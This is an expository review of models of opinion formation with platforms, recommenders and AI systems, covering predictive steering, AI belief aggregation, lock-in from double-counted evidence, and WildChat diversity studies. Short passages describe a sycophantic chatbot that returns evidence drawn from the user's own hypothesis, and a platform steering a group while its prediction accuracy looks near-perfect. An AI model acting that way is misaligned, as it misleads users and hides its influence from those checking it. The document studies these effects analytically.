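The extra node in Theorem 2 has no opinion of its own, so it changes how much each person's opinion counts but can't introduce a new one. A news outlet with a fixed position can introduce one, as Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* by adding media sources to a network without a predictive platform.

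Suppose 1,000 people have ten friends each and give their innate opinion the same weight as one friend. One source accounts for 1/11 of every opinion they form, and its position is 20 per cent above the group's average innate opinion. If the source never changes its position, the formula that Out and colleagues derive for regular networks puts the group's final average 10 per cent above its innate average. If the source starts at the same position but updates its opinion like everyone else, it raises the average by at most 0.12 per cent. Discussion in this model preserves the sum of all opinions, including the source's, so the source can add at most its own innate opinion to the total of the other 1,000.

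Out and colleagues also let the process repeat, with each period's final opinions becoming the next period's innate ones. Two sources take positions a fixed percentage above and below the current average, and the higher one reaches more people. With the numbers from the example, an innate average of 0.5 and 60 per cent of people connected to the higher source, the average rises by 2 per cent per period and passes 0.83 after 25 periods, when the higher source reaches the top of the scale. A source that stays a little ahead of its audience can lead it well past where the source began.

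### Pushing one person

In Wu and colleagues' steering rule, the platform predicts the same value s for one person, whatever that person expresses, and predicts perfectly for everyone else. Theorem 3 assumes that everyone is friends with everyone and has the same α, strictly between 0 and 1. All innate opinions are 0, so any nonzero final opinion is due to the push. The pushed person has platform susceptibility β, one bystander ignores the platform, and everyone else has platform susceptibility γ. Wu and colleagues prove that the bystander's final opinion and the group's mean both rise with γ.

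With ten people, α = 0.5 and discussions that last until opinions settle, each person ends the day at 9/19 of their own starting opinion plus 1/19 of the sum of all ten. The pushed person starts every day at βs, the bystander at 0, and each of the other eight at γ times their own last opinion. Let p, o and b be the final opinions of the pushed person, each of the eight others, and the bystander, all measured as shares of βs:

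p = (9 + 1 + 8γo)/19

o = (9γo + 1 + 8γo)/19

b = (1 + 8γo)/19

The second equation gives o = 1/(19 − 17γ), and the other two then give p and b.

| γ | Pushed person | Each of the eight others | Bystander | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.546 | 0.095 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| 0.9 | 0.629 | 0.270 | 0.155 | 0.295 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.500 |

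The bystander's shift grows fivefold between γ = 0 and γ = 1, although the platform shows the pushed person the same thing throughout. On the first day, the others move slightly toward the pushed person. The platform records their new opinions and shows them back as predictions, so the others start the next day a little higher and move again.

The bystander also limits the effect. When γ is 1, only the pushed person and the bystander have starting opinions that stay the same every morning, and the other eight people end halfway between them. If the bystander also followed the platform completely, all nine would end at βs.

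The closed form in Wu and colleagues' appendix gives higher values, 0.173 at γ = 0.9 and 0.345 at γ = 1, because its denominator contains an extra term, −γ²ψ₁ψ₂, where ψ₁ = 9/19 and ψ₂ = 1/19. Solving the three equations gives the same formula without that term. The bystander's shift and the mean still rise with γ, so the theorem's conclusion holds.

With 1,000 people instead of ten, the bystander's shift is 0.0005 at γ = 0, 0.0027 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.9 the loop still multiplies the effect by more than five, but the result is tiny because the pushed person is only one of 1,000. At γ = 1 the effect is large in a group of any size, but with 1,000 people it would take about 2,300 days to come within 10% of its final value. To move a large population, a platform would have to push many people or choose carefully whom to push.

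Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas studied that choice without a predictive loop. According to Out and colleagues' summary, they looked for the k people whose opinions, if fixed at 1, would raise the sum of everyone's opinions the most. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the person who raises the sum most achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. Wu and colleagues suggest revisiting such results to account for retraining, since a calculation for a single discussion gives only a lower bound on the effect.

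### Why the push is hard to measure

Wu and colleagues also think that standard causal designs may underestimate a platform's power. In the ten-person example, a researcher might compare the pushed person with the bystander, who ignores the platform and looks like a natural control. Because the push moves the bystander too, the difference between them is 9/19 of βs, or 0.474, for every γ, even though the group's mean shift rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Comparing the pushed person with one of the other eight is worse, because that difference falls from 0.474 at γ = 0 to 0.237 at γ = 1. A one-day experiment would also miss most of the effect, because the bystander moves by only 0.053 on the first day, whatever γ is.

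Checking the platform's accuracy doesn't reveal the push either. When γ, β and s all equal 1, the predictions for nine of the ten people are exactly right at the fixed point. The platform predicts 1 for the pushed person, who expresses 0.737. The average squared error is only 0.007, although the platform has moved the group's mean opinion from 0 to 0.5.

As with homogenisation, the amplification requires that people would otherwise return to their innate opinions each morning.

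### The simulations

Wu and colleagues tested both effects on their Yelp and Pokec networks, again with the platform observing 80 per cent of users. For partial observation, they picked a random unobserved user and made this user fully stubborn. They then ran the loop twice, setting the innate opinions of a random 10 per cent of the observed users to 1 before the second run. The stubborn user's opinion settled at a different value in each run, whether the platform predicted the observed average or used linear regression.

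The result for the average follows from the formula for unobserved people, so the regression is the more informative test. A regression estimates how opinions relate to features of users' profiles. When the observed users' opinions change, the weights on those features change, and so does the prediction for the stubborn user. People with similar profiles then have the main influence on that prediction, as in the laptop example.

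The steering experiment pushed a random 10 per cent of users toward 1, about 216 people on Pokec, and tracked one random user who ignored the platform. With repeated retraining, this user's opinion moved further from its innate value. It also passed the level it reached in a comparison run where only the pushed users followed the platform. The same happened with imperfect predictors.

These runs extend the theorems to incomplete networks and people whose susceptibilities differ, but they again centre the platform susceptibilities on 0.9, which makes the loop strong. In the ten-person example, a γ of 0.9 triples the bystander's shift, while a γ of 0.5 raises it by less than 40 per cent.

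Convergence was also less certain with a more flexible predictor. The first version of the paper included runs with a small neural network, and when the platform saw only some people, opinions sometimes diverged without a clear trend. Wu and colleagues left the stability of that case to future work.

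## One AI system that averages everyone's beliefs and reports back

The platform in Wu and colleagues' model shows each person a prediction about that person, whereas a chatbot gives everyone much the same answer, compiled from what many people have written. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add such a system to the DeGroot model and ask whether it helps a group find the truth.

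In their model, everyone wants to estimate the same unknown number, for instance how well a vaccine works on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person starts with a belief equal to the true value plus an independent error, and receives no further evidence. After that, people hear only one another and the AI:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − r_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + r_i a(t)

a(t+1) = m a(t) + (1 − m) Σ_i q_i x_i(t)

Here a(t) is the AI's output in round t, and r_i is person i's *reliance* on it. The *training weights* q_i sum to 1 and set how much each person's beliefs count in the training data. People who write more online might have larger weights. The *memory weight* m is the share of its previous output that the AI keeps at each update, so an AI with m = 0.9 changes slowly, while one with m = 0.1 nearly matches the current average.

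In the first round, unlike later ones, people average their neighbours' beliefs without the AI. The AI's first output is everyone's original beliefs, averaged using the training weights. This output strongly affects the final result.

### Where beliefs settle

The two rules combine into one matrix.

| | Weight on the AI's output | Weights on people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| AI's next output | m | (1 − m) q |
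| Person i's next belief | r_i | (1 − r_i) × row i of W |

The first row sums to m + (1 − m) = 1, and each of the others to r_i + (1 − r_i) = 1. The AI is therefore one more member of a DeGroot group, and the spectral radius is exactly 1. Proposition 1 of Acemoglu and colleagues shows that the combined matrix is primitive, so that people and AI reach a consensus, if W is primitive, m lies strictly between 0 and 1, every reliance is below 1, and at least one is above 0. The result still holds if W is only irreducible, because the AI gives weight to its own last output. Adding the AI would stop the endless swapping in the chain of A, B and C.

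Since beliefs always settle, what remains is to find the consensus. As in any DeGroot model, some weighted sum of the beliefs and the AI's output never changes. Let u be the AI's weight in that sum and v_i the weight of person i, with the v_i scaled to sum to 1. For the sum to stay constant, the weights must satisfy

u = m u + Σ_i v_i r_i

v_j = (1 − m) u q_j + Σ_i v_i (1 − r_i) W_ij

Write b for Σ v_i r_i, the average reliance on the AI, weighted by people's long-run influence. The first equation gives u = b/(1 − m). The AI's share of the total weight u + 1, which is the weight of its first snapshot in the final consensus, is then

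b / (b + 1 − m)

With b = 0.2, the snapshot's share of the consensus is 0.67 at a memory weight of 0.9 and 0.18 at 0.1. The rest comes from people's beliefs after the first round, averaged with the weights v_i. Substituting (1 − m)u = b into the second equation removes m, so the memory weight doesn't affect the v_i, only the snapshot's share.

### The learning gap

The original errors are independent and equally large, so the best estimate from the group's information is the plain average of the original beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues define the *learning gap* as the distance between the consensus and this average. The AI improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it.

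In one example of the chain in which people also listen to themselves, three people have original beliefs of 0, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.6. Each person has a reliance of 0.2, and the AI gives all three equal training weights.

| | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.629 | 0.029 |
| AI with memory weight 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.024 |
| AI with memory weight 0.9 | 0.610 | 0.010 |

Without the AI, B has too much influence because both of the others listen to B. The AI's first snapshot contains people's beliefs before B has influenced anyone, and a slow AI keeps repeating that snapshot while people talk. An AI that updates quickly soon replaces it with beliefs that B has already shaped.

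The benefit depends on when the AI starts. If it first collected people's beliefs after they had reached their own consensus of 0.629, it would report 0.629 and the gap would stay the same.

### Two groups and an AI that must work everywhere

Acemoglu and colleagues then divide people into a majority and a minority. *Homophily*, h, is the chance of a link between two people in the same group divided by the chance of a link between two people in different groups. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and h is 5, a majority member gives 10/11 of their attention to their own group, and a minority member gives 5/7 to theirs.

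The majority starts with a belief of 1 and the minority with a belief of 0, so the consensus equals the majority's share of influence. The plain average is 0.667, the majority's share of the population. Without an AI, the consensus is 0.759, because the majority hears little from outside its group while the minority hears a good deal. The learning gap, which is the difference between the consensus and the plain average, is 0.092.

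Whether an AI narrows this gap depends on the majority's share of the training weight and on who uses the AI. Suppose the majority's training share is 0.667, equal to its share of the population, and the memory weight is 0.1. If the majority ignores the AI and the minority has a reliance of 0.5, the consensus rises to 0.798 and the gap widens to 0.131, because the AI mostly carries the majority's beliefs to the minority.

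A designer could prevent this by cutting the majority's training share to 0.45. But if the majority relies entirely on the AI and the minority ignores it, the same AI overcorrects. The consensus falls to 0.485, and the gap is 0.181.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that in any given environment the AI improves learning exactly when the majority's training share lies within a certain interval. To improve learning *robustly*, the AI must have a training share that lies within the intervals of all the environments that might occur. The main theorem's limits on this share come from the two extreme cases above. A majority that ignores the AI gives the lowest upper limit, and a majority that relies on it completely while the minority ignores it gives the highest lower limit. For h = 5, the limits are as follows.

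| Memory weight | Share must be below | Share must be above | Shares that always help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.62 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.69 |

As the memory weight rises, the upper limit rises and the lower limit falls. Theorem 2 therefore gives a threshold for the memory weight, below which no range of training weights improves learning in every environment and above which some range does. The theorem allows each group's reliance to take any value between 0 and 1, and homophily to vary between two bounds. The lower must exceed twice the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, and the upper must exceed 20 times that ratio. Under these conditions, the proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5.

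It can be much higher. With a majority twice the size of the minority, the limits in the proof give these thresholds.

| Possible values of homophily | Threshold for the memory weight |
|---|---|
| exactly 5 | 0.69 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.90 |
| 5 to 41 | 0.98 |

Only the last row meets the theorem's conditions, since 20 times the ratio is 40. At a memory weight of 0.98, the AI needs 34 rounds to replace half of an old output. The conditions are strict partly because the theorem covers networks in which links within a group are 41 times as likely as links between groups.

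The demand for robustness also matters, because Acemoglu and colleagues prove in an appendix that if the designer knows the homophily, the group sizes and both groups' reliance, some range of training weights improves learning at any speed. For example, if h is 5 and both groups have a reliance of 0.2, an AI with a memory weight of 0.1 improves learning whenever the majority's training share is between 0.28 and 0.76, and it closes the gap completely at 0.52.

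If the two groups are known to rely on the AI equally, training weights that match the population bring the consensus closer to the plain average than it would be without an AI, at every updating speed and level of homophily. With those weights, the first snapshot equals the plain average, and everything else in the consensus lies between that average and the consensus without an AI. The theorem therefore shows that a fast AI can't be safe against every pattern of use, which is a weaker claim than that fast updating makes groups less informed. Acemoglu and colleagues do not examine whether a fast AI would help on average across plausible environments.

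They compare the failure to *model collapse*, the decline in quality when AI models train on the output of earlier models. The resemblance is loose, since beliefs in their model always converge and the learning gap stays bounded.

### Favouring the majority or the minority

To isolate the effect of the training weights, Acemoglu and colleagues next assume that both groups have the same reliance. If the majority is π times as large as the minority and its training share is above π²/(π² + 1), the AI always makes learning worse, and the gap grows with homophily. For a majority twice the size of the minority, this threshold is 0.8. Without an AI, the majority's influence rises toward 0.8 as homophily grows but stays below it, so a training share above 0.8 pushes the consensus further from the plain average.

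Favouring the minority has a less regular effect. The table shows the learning gap when the majority is twice as large as the minority but its training share is 0.4, with a reliance of 0.1 and a memory weight of 0.5.

| Homophily | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.129 | 0.156 |

When the groups mix freely, the majority has hardly any excess influence to correct, so favouring the minority overcorrects. At moderate homophily the two biases nearly cancel. When the groups hardly talk to each other, the AI becomes the main link between them, and as homophily grows the consensus approaches the training share, here 0.4. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the AI harms, then helps, then harms again as homophily rises whenever the majority's training share is below one half and reliance is low enough.

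### Local and global systems

The next version of the model has two topics, and each group has evidence only about its own. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a global AI, which uses the same training weights for both topics, with two *local aggregators*, such as specialised AI models or local newspapers. Each local aggregator covers one topic and trains only on the group that knows about it. Each group relies more on the aggregator for its own topic than the other group does.

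On each topic, the informed group starts at 1 and the uninformed group at 0, and the best possible consensus is 1. With a majority twice the size of the minority and h = 5, the gaps without any aggregator are 0.241 on the majority's topic and 0.759 on the minority's. If the memory weight is 0.5 and people rely on their own group's aggregator with weight 0.2 and on the other group's with weight 0.1, the gaps fall to 0.144 and 0.491. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators narrow both gaps at any speed.

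A global AI does worse than the local ones on at least one topic. Its consensus gives the majority the same influence on both topics, so the two gaps always sum to 1. For example, if that influence is 0.7, the gap is 0.3 on the majority's topic and 0.7 on the minority's. The gaps also sum to 1 without any aggregator. Local aggregators narrow both gaps, which brings the sum below 1, so a global AI can't match them on both topics.

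The argument depends on the global AI using the same weights for every topic. An AI that gave doctors more weight on medicine and farmers more weight on crops would count as a set of local aggregators, even if one company ran it. The model also treats people with no evidence as believing 0 rather than having no belief, so including them in the training data distorts the average by pulling it toward 0.

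### Adding stubborn people

The model excludes fully stubborn people because it requires that everyone can influence everyone else. If a stubborn person is added and everyone listens to them at least indirectly, all beliefs converge to that person's, as Ghaderi and Srikant found for groups without an AI. The same holds with an AI because it acts as one more member who only averages. Its output converges to the same belief, so neither its speed nor its training weights can change the learning gap.

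When several fully stubborn people disagree, the limit still depends on the training weights q_i but not on the memory weight m. At a fixed point, a = m a + (1 − m) Σ q_i x_i, which reduces to a = Σ q_i x_i for any m below 1. Suppose A and C in the chain are fully stubborn at 0 and 1, and B has a reliance of 0.2 on the AI and divides the remaining weight equally between A and C. If the AI gives A a training weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, its output settles at 0.29 and B settles at 0.46, compared with 0.5 without the AI. The distance to this limit shrinks tenfold in two rounds at a memory weight of 0.1 and in 23 rounds at 0.9.

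Even slight stubbornness eventually removes the slow AI's advantage. Suppose that, in the example with a learning gap of 0.010, everyone keeps 0.1 per cent of their original belief in each round. At a memory weight of 0.9, the group still gathers near 0.610 at first, then drifts toward about 0.624, the limit for every memory weight. Covering nine tenths of that distance takes around 6,900 rounds, so the first snapshot can have a long effect, though not a permanent one.

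### If the network amplifies errors

Acemoglu and colleagues' result that beliefs always settle follows from rows that sum to 1. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, drop that restriction. They track how far people's beliefs are from the truth, a quantity they call distortion, and assume that a network can magnify it through resharing and ranking algorithms. Let g be this amplification, s the share of information that people get from AI, d the share of distortion that they correct or forget each round, and c the share of the AI's distortion that a regulator filters out. In the long run, the average distortion in society, e, and the AI's distortion, z, follow

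e(t+1) = (1 − d)(1 − s) g e(t) + (1 − d) s (1 − c) z(t)

z(t+1) = m z(t) + (1 − m) e(t)

The second row sums to 1, but the first need not. Bos and Bosi show that distortion dies out if and only if the spectral radius of this two-by-two matrix is below 1, which means that the first row must sum to less than 1:

(1 − d) [(1 − s) g + s (1 − c)] < 1

Suppose people get 20 per cent of their information from AI and correct 10 per cent of distortion each round, and their conversations multiply distortion by g. Without a filter, the row sums to 0.9 if g is 1, so distortion dies out, and to 1.044 if g is 1.2, so distortion grows. In the second case, filtering out just over 24 per cent of the AI's distortion stops the growth. If g is 1.4, distortion grows even with a perfect filter, because conversations amplify it faster than people correct it.

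The memory weight m doesn't appear in the condition and affects only the rate of growth. In the example with g = 1.2, growth is 1.7 per cent a round when m is 0.9 and 3.7 per cent when m is 0.1. A larger share of AI information cannot make a stable system unstable here, because the formula amplifies only what passes between people.

Bos and Bosi assume that real networks amplify distortion this much and do not estimate the amplification from data. Their linear rule is also an approximation that holds only near the truth, so it can predict that small errors will grow when the spectral radius is above 1, but not where beliefs will end up.

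## People and a language model that trust each other too much: the lock-in model

In Bos and Bosi's model, a spectral radius above 1 makes errors grow without limit. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop between people and a language model in which the same condition makes confidence grow without limit. Beliefs stay bounded but stop improving before they reach the truth.

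In the lock-in model, N agents estimate an unknown number μ. Every round, each agent takes a new measurement, which equals μ plus an independent random error with variance σ². The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. One measurement has precision 1/σ² and the average of t independent measurements has precision t/σ², so precision in units of 1/σ² is the number of measurements averaged.

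Each agent keeps two beliefs. The private belief m is the plain average of the agent's own measurements, with precision t after t rounds. The aggregate belief z also takes in what the others say. Agents see only one another's aggregate beliefs and the precision q that each claims for them. The *trust matrix* T lists how much of j's claimed precision agent i accepts. An entry of 0 means that i ignores j, 0.1 that i counts a tenth of j's claim, and 1 that i accepts it in full. The rules are

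q_i(t+1) = (t+1) + Σ_j T_ij q_j(t)

z_i(t+1) = [(t+1) m_i(t+1) + Σ_j T_ij q_j(t) z_j(t)] / q_i(t+1)

These are the correct Bayesian rules for combining independent sources. The sources here aren't independent, because j's belief already contains what i said earlier.

### Counting the same evidence again

The simplest case has one AI and N − 1 people who don't talk to each other. The AI's trust in each person, λ₁, represents how strongly its training follows people's preferences. Each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. In an example with 100 people, every trust value is 1.

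| Round | Measurements the whole group has made | Precision the AI claims | Precision each person claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 202 | 102 | 3 |
| 3 | 303 | 303 | 105 |
| 4 | 404 | 10,504 | 307 |

In round 3 the AI claims 303 measurements, which happens to be the number made. But 100 of them are copies of the AI's first measurement, which every person had accepted in round 2 and passed back. The rest are three of the AI's own measurements and 200 of the people's. By round 4 the AI claims 26 times as much evidence as exists.

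### The threshold

Every agent converges to μ with probability 1 if the spectral radius of T is below 1, but at least one agent has probability zero of converging to μ if the spectral radius is above 1 (Theorem 3.2).

The theorem holds for the aggregate belief z, whose error the proof in the appendix bounds. The printed statement is about the private belief m instead, which can't be right because m is an average of independent measurements and converges to μ whatever T is.

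Unrolling the rules shows why. In round t, the number of times that i's belief counts a measurement j made in round τ is the entry in row i and column j of I + T + T² + … + T^(t−τ). If ρ(T) is below 1, this sum approaches a fixed matrix, so all old measurements from the same agent count equally, and their errors average out as more arrive. If ρ(T) is above 1, the last term dominates and grows like ρ^(t−τ). For a primitive T, the first round's measurements then count ρ times as much as the second's and ρ² times as much as the third's. With ρ = 2, half of the final belief comes from the first round and a quarter from the second. Later measurements can't correct the early errors because their share of the total is too small.

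The published theorem has one mistake in its proof and another in its statement. In the proof, the weight of round k shrinks as ρ to the power −(1 + 2 + … + k), which is much too fast, but the conclusion still holds because the error keeps a positive variance either way. According to the theorem, all agents also miss the truth if T is invertible. A counterexample is two pairs of agents, with mutual trust 2 in one pair and 0.5 in the other, where neither pair listens to the other. T is invertible and its spectral radius is 2, but the second pair still finds the truth. An agent misses the truth if it listens, directly or through others, to a group whose own spectral radius is above 1.

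### One AI and many people

For the AI and its users, an eigenvector has one entry a for the AI and the same entry h for every person, so an eigenvalue η must satisfy

η a = (N − 1) λ₁ h and η h = λ₂ a

Substituting one into the other gives η² = (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂, so the spectral radius is √((N − 1) λ₁ λ₂). When a belief goes from the AI to N − 1 people and back, its claimed precision is multiplied by (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂. This takes two rounds, so the factor per round is the square root. With 101 agents, mutual trust just above 0.1 is enough for lock-in. When the spectral radius is exactly 1, the group still finds the truth, but it becomes more and more overconfident as it does so.

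In the averaging models, giving more weight to one person means giving less to another, which keeps the spectral radius from exceeding 1. Trust in the lock-in model has no such limit. An AI that accepts a tenth of the precision of each of 100 people, for example, has a row sum of 10. The beliefs are still averages, because the shares in the rule for z always sum to 1, so they stay within the range of the measurements. The spectral radius therefore determines whether the beliefs reach the truth, whereas in most of the earlier models it determines whether the process settles.

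Above the threshold, the beliefs of the AI and its users don't strictly settle, because the matrix also has the eigenvalue −√((N − 1) λ₁ λ₂), just as the swapping chain has −1. With 100 people and full trust, the AI's belief in late even rounds consists almost entirely of the people's first measurements. In odd rounds it is one third the AI's own first measurement and nearly two thirds the people's first two. The AI alternates between these two values forever, and the people follow one round behind. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that changes slowly over time, but the theorem they use requires primitive matrices, and this one isn't primitive.

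### How false the false belief is

In the theorem, a belief is false if it differs from μ at all. The rules also determine how far off the belief is. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the AI's belief in late rounds, for 100 people and one AI with equal trust in both directions. It gives both values where even and odd rounds differ.

| Trust | Spectral radius | Typical error, as a share of σ | Independent measurements that would do as well |
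|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | shrinks to 0 | no limit |
| 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.02 | about 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.07 or 0.09 | 194 or 135 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 or 0.33 | 106 or 9 |

Just above the threshold, the group stops learning after collecting about 25 rounds' worth of evidence, and its belief is very accurate. With full trust, the belief can be only as accurate as the average of nine measurements, even though the group makes a hundred or more every round. Crossing the threshold therefore does little damage, but the damage grows with the distance above it. The model assumes unbiased errors. If the early evidence all leaned one way, the group would lock in that bias too.

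Whether real systems are above the threshold depends on how trust changes with group size. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, but they add in a footnote that people discount large groups, and that a poll of five million may move someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' claims instead of adding them up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the spectral radius would be √λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues are right that lock-in can occur with any number of agents, but for a personalised AI with a single user the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, which requires trust above 1 on at least one side.

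People who ignore the AI converge to the truth themselves, and they lower the spectral radius, because only people who trust the AI send its beliefs back to it. If 100 people and the AI trust each other to degree 0.12, (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ is 1.44. If 31 of the people ignore the AI, it falls to 0.99 and everyone finds the truth. If only ten do, it is 1.30, and those ten can't bring the others to the truth. Their claimed precision grows by one measurement a round while everyone else's grows by a constant factor, so the AI gives them less and less weight, even though they are right. By contrast, one fully stubborn person in the Friedkin-Johnsen model can pull everyone to their opinion.

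### Related work on repeated evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studies a single user who tells a chatbot their hypothesis about a pattern. A sycophantic chatbot answers with examples drawn from that hypothesis rather than from the world, and the user treats them as independent evidence. On average, these examples match what the user already expected, so across a population of such users, the conversation does not change the probability of choosing each hypothesis. The population gets no closer to the truth, even though every user updates by Bayes' rule. Unlike in the lock-in model, this happens without feedback from the users to the AI's training.

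A possible remedy is to teach models to count each piece of evidence only once. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models on synthetic reports, each of which stated whether it was a new observation or relayed an old one. The training penalised any change in the model's answer when a report added nothing new, and rewarded the correct Bayesian change when it did. A comparison model trained only on correct probabilities shifted its answer by about 1 in log-odds after eight relays of the same observation, enough to turn a 50 per cent probability into 73 per cent. The new training cut this shift by 89 to 91 per cent, and the error in responding to new evidence by 41 to 44 per cent.

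Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop of three rounds in which a more confident model caused simulated people to repeat its claims more often. The new training reduced the drift there too, but the prompts stated where each report came from. Users rarely say which of their beliefs came from a chatbot, and the training doesn't teach a model to find out.

### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using 100 agents that each ran on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano and started with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round the agents consulted an adviser, also GPT-4.1-Nano, which they believed to be an expert but which had only the group's opinions to draw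 on. They then updated their opinions according to an assigned level of trust. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposed statements.

Diversity fell on all four topics, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, opinions began in two clusters with a mean near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The result held across eight runs.

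The loss of diversity fits the hypothesis. The move to the extremes doesn't follow from the formal model, in which a belief is always a weighted average of the measurements, and probably came partly from the prompts. Agents had to state their opinion in fewer than ten words, take an unambiguous stance and avoid calling the issue complex. The adviser had to choose one of the existing opinions, and a group that keeps copying single opinions can lose variety by chance even if nobody double-counts evidence. One end of the Ginsburg scale was also a fairly mild view, that her decision was a personal choice that doesn't diminish her legacy. The simulation can show that opinions converge, but not that they converge on something false, because these topics have no measured truth.

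Such results can depend heavily on how the simulation is designed. In an earlier version, simulated users consulted a tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, the list collapsed into a single topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus in the other. The cause appeared to be a rule that cut the list back to 100 items each round. The lock-in disappeared when Qiu and colleagues removed the rule, and they dropped the design.

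### Do new GPT versions narrow what people talk about?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held with GPT models through a free website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters above. Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, is based on how large a cluster is needed to contain both concepts in randomly chosen pairs. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. If the tree had a million concepts and all of a group's concepts fell in one cluster of a thousand, with no narrower grouping, it would be 0.5. The main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

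The lock-in hypothesis predicts that diversity falls over time, and that it starts to fall faster when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. Results for the first prediction were mixed. Diversity on value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations, and both trends were statistically significant. When all concepts were included, diversity fell for both models.

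Qiu and colleagues tested the second prediction by fitting curves to diversity before and after three version changes and checking for a sudden change in slope. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden change on the day of the switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three dates (p < 0.05). The result was weakest for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, where only one of the five alternative measures fell significantly and another, the spread of conversations over topics, rose (p = 0.06).

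A further regression covered the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for identity, language, time and how far they were into their use of the site. Each additional version change was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were significant. Those two depend on the same division of concepts into topics, so they do not confirm each other independently. The effects were small, about a seventh of the residual standard deviation, and about an eighth for the main measure (p = 0.07). Among less active users, diversity rose with use, perhaps because people who found the model unhelpful left or because newcomers discovered more uses for it.

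Even a real kink could have causes other than the loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent human data, and it may suit some kinds of request better than others. The mix of users can also change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot users as a group changed considerably over six months, but mostly because later arrivals behaved differently from earlier ones. Changes within individuals were about a third as large. The paper also found that WildChat overrepresents highly proficient users, so its trends may not hold for typical ones. Individual Copilot users narrowed the range of their tasks and subjects by 10 to 30 per cent over time. In WildChat, users with low and middle activity broadened theirs, and the most active showed no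 significant change.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. Users settled on two to four ways of phrasing within about five sessions, but they kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate and did not become more like one another. When they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more exploratory again, which shows that a new model can loosen habits as well as narrow them. This doesn't directly contradict the kinks, because the move to GPT-4 was a bigger switch than an update within one model family, and phrasing is not the same as ideas.

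Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why diversity drops when versions change. They suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters what a chatbot tells some users, or experiments by the companies that run the chatbots.

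## Recommenders that follow clicks and push a user toward an extreme

In the models above, beliefs stay within the range of the opinions or measurements that feed them, unless a network amplifies errors. A recommender that follows clicks can move opinions outside that range by supplying more extreme content, because the item a person is most likely to click may be more extreme than the person's own opinion. The models in this section place opinions and items on a scale that usually runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral.

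### One reader and two kinds of article

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one person who reads a news aggregator. Every article takes a side on a single issue, such as immigration, and has position +1 or −1. After each article the reader's opinion becomes

x(t+1) = a x* + b x(t) + c u(t)

Here x* is the innate opinion and u(t) is the article's position. The weights a, b and c are nonnegative and sum to 1. The headline alone influences the reader's opinion, and every article gets the same weight whether or not the reader clicks. Any one-sidedness in the opinion must therefore come from the mix of articles.

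A reader with opinion x clicks on an article with position u with probability 1/2 + xu/2, so a reader at 0.6 clicks on 80 per cent of the +1 articles and 20 per cent of the −1 articles. The aggregator records only the clicks. It begins by showing one article from each side, then compares the share of +1 articles clicked so far with the share of −1 articles clicked. It shows an article from the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and from the other side with probability ε, which is 0.05 in most of the simulations.

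In the simulations, each reader ended up with a lasting majority of one side. If that side is +1, the expected opinion converges to

[a x* + c(1 − 2ε)] / (a + c)

If the majority is −1, the c term changes sign. The reader's opinion keeps fluctuating around the limit because articles from the other side still appear sometimes. Rossi and colleagues derived the limit by assuming that a majority lasts, then checked when that assumption is consistent. They did not prove that a majority must last. In the long run, the click shares of the two sides differ by the reader's average opinion, so a +1 majority can last only if its limit is positive.

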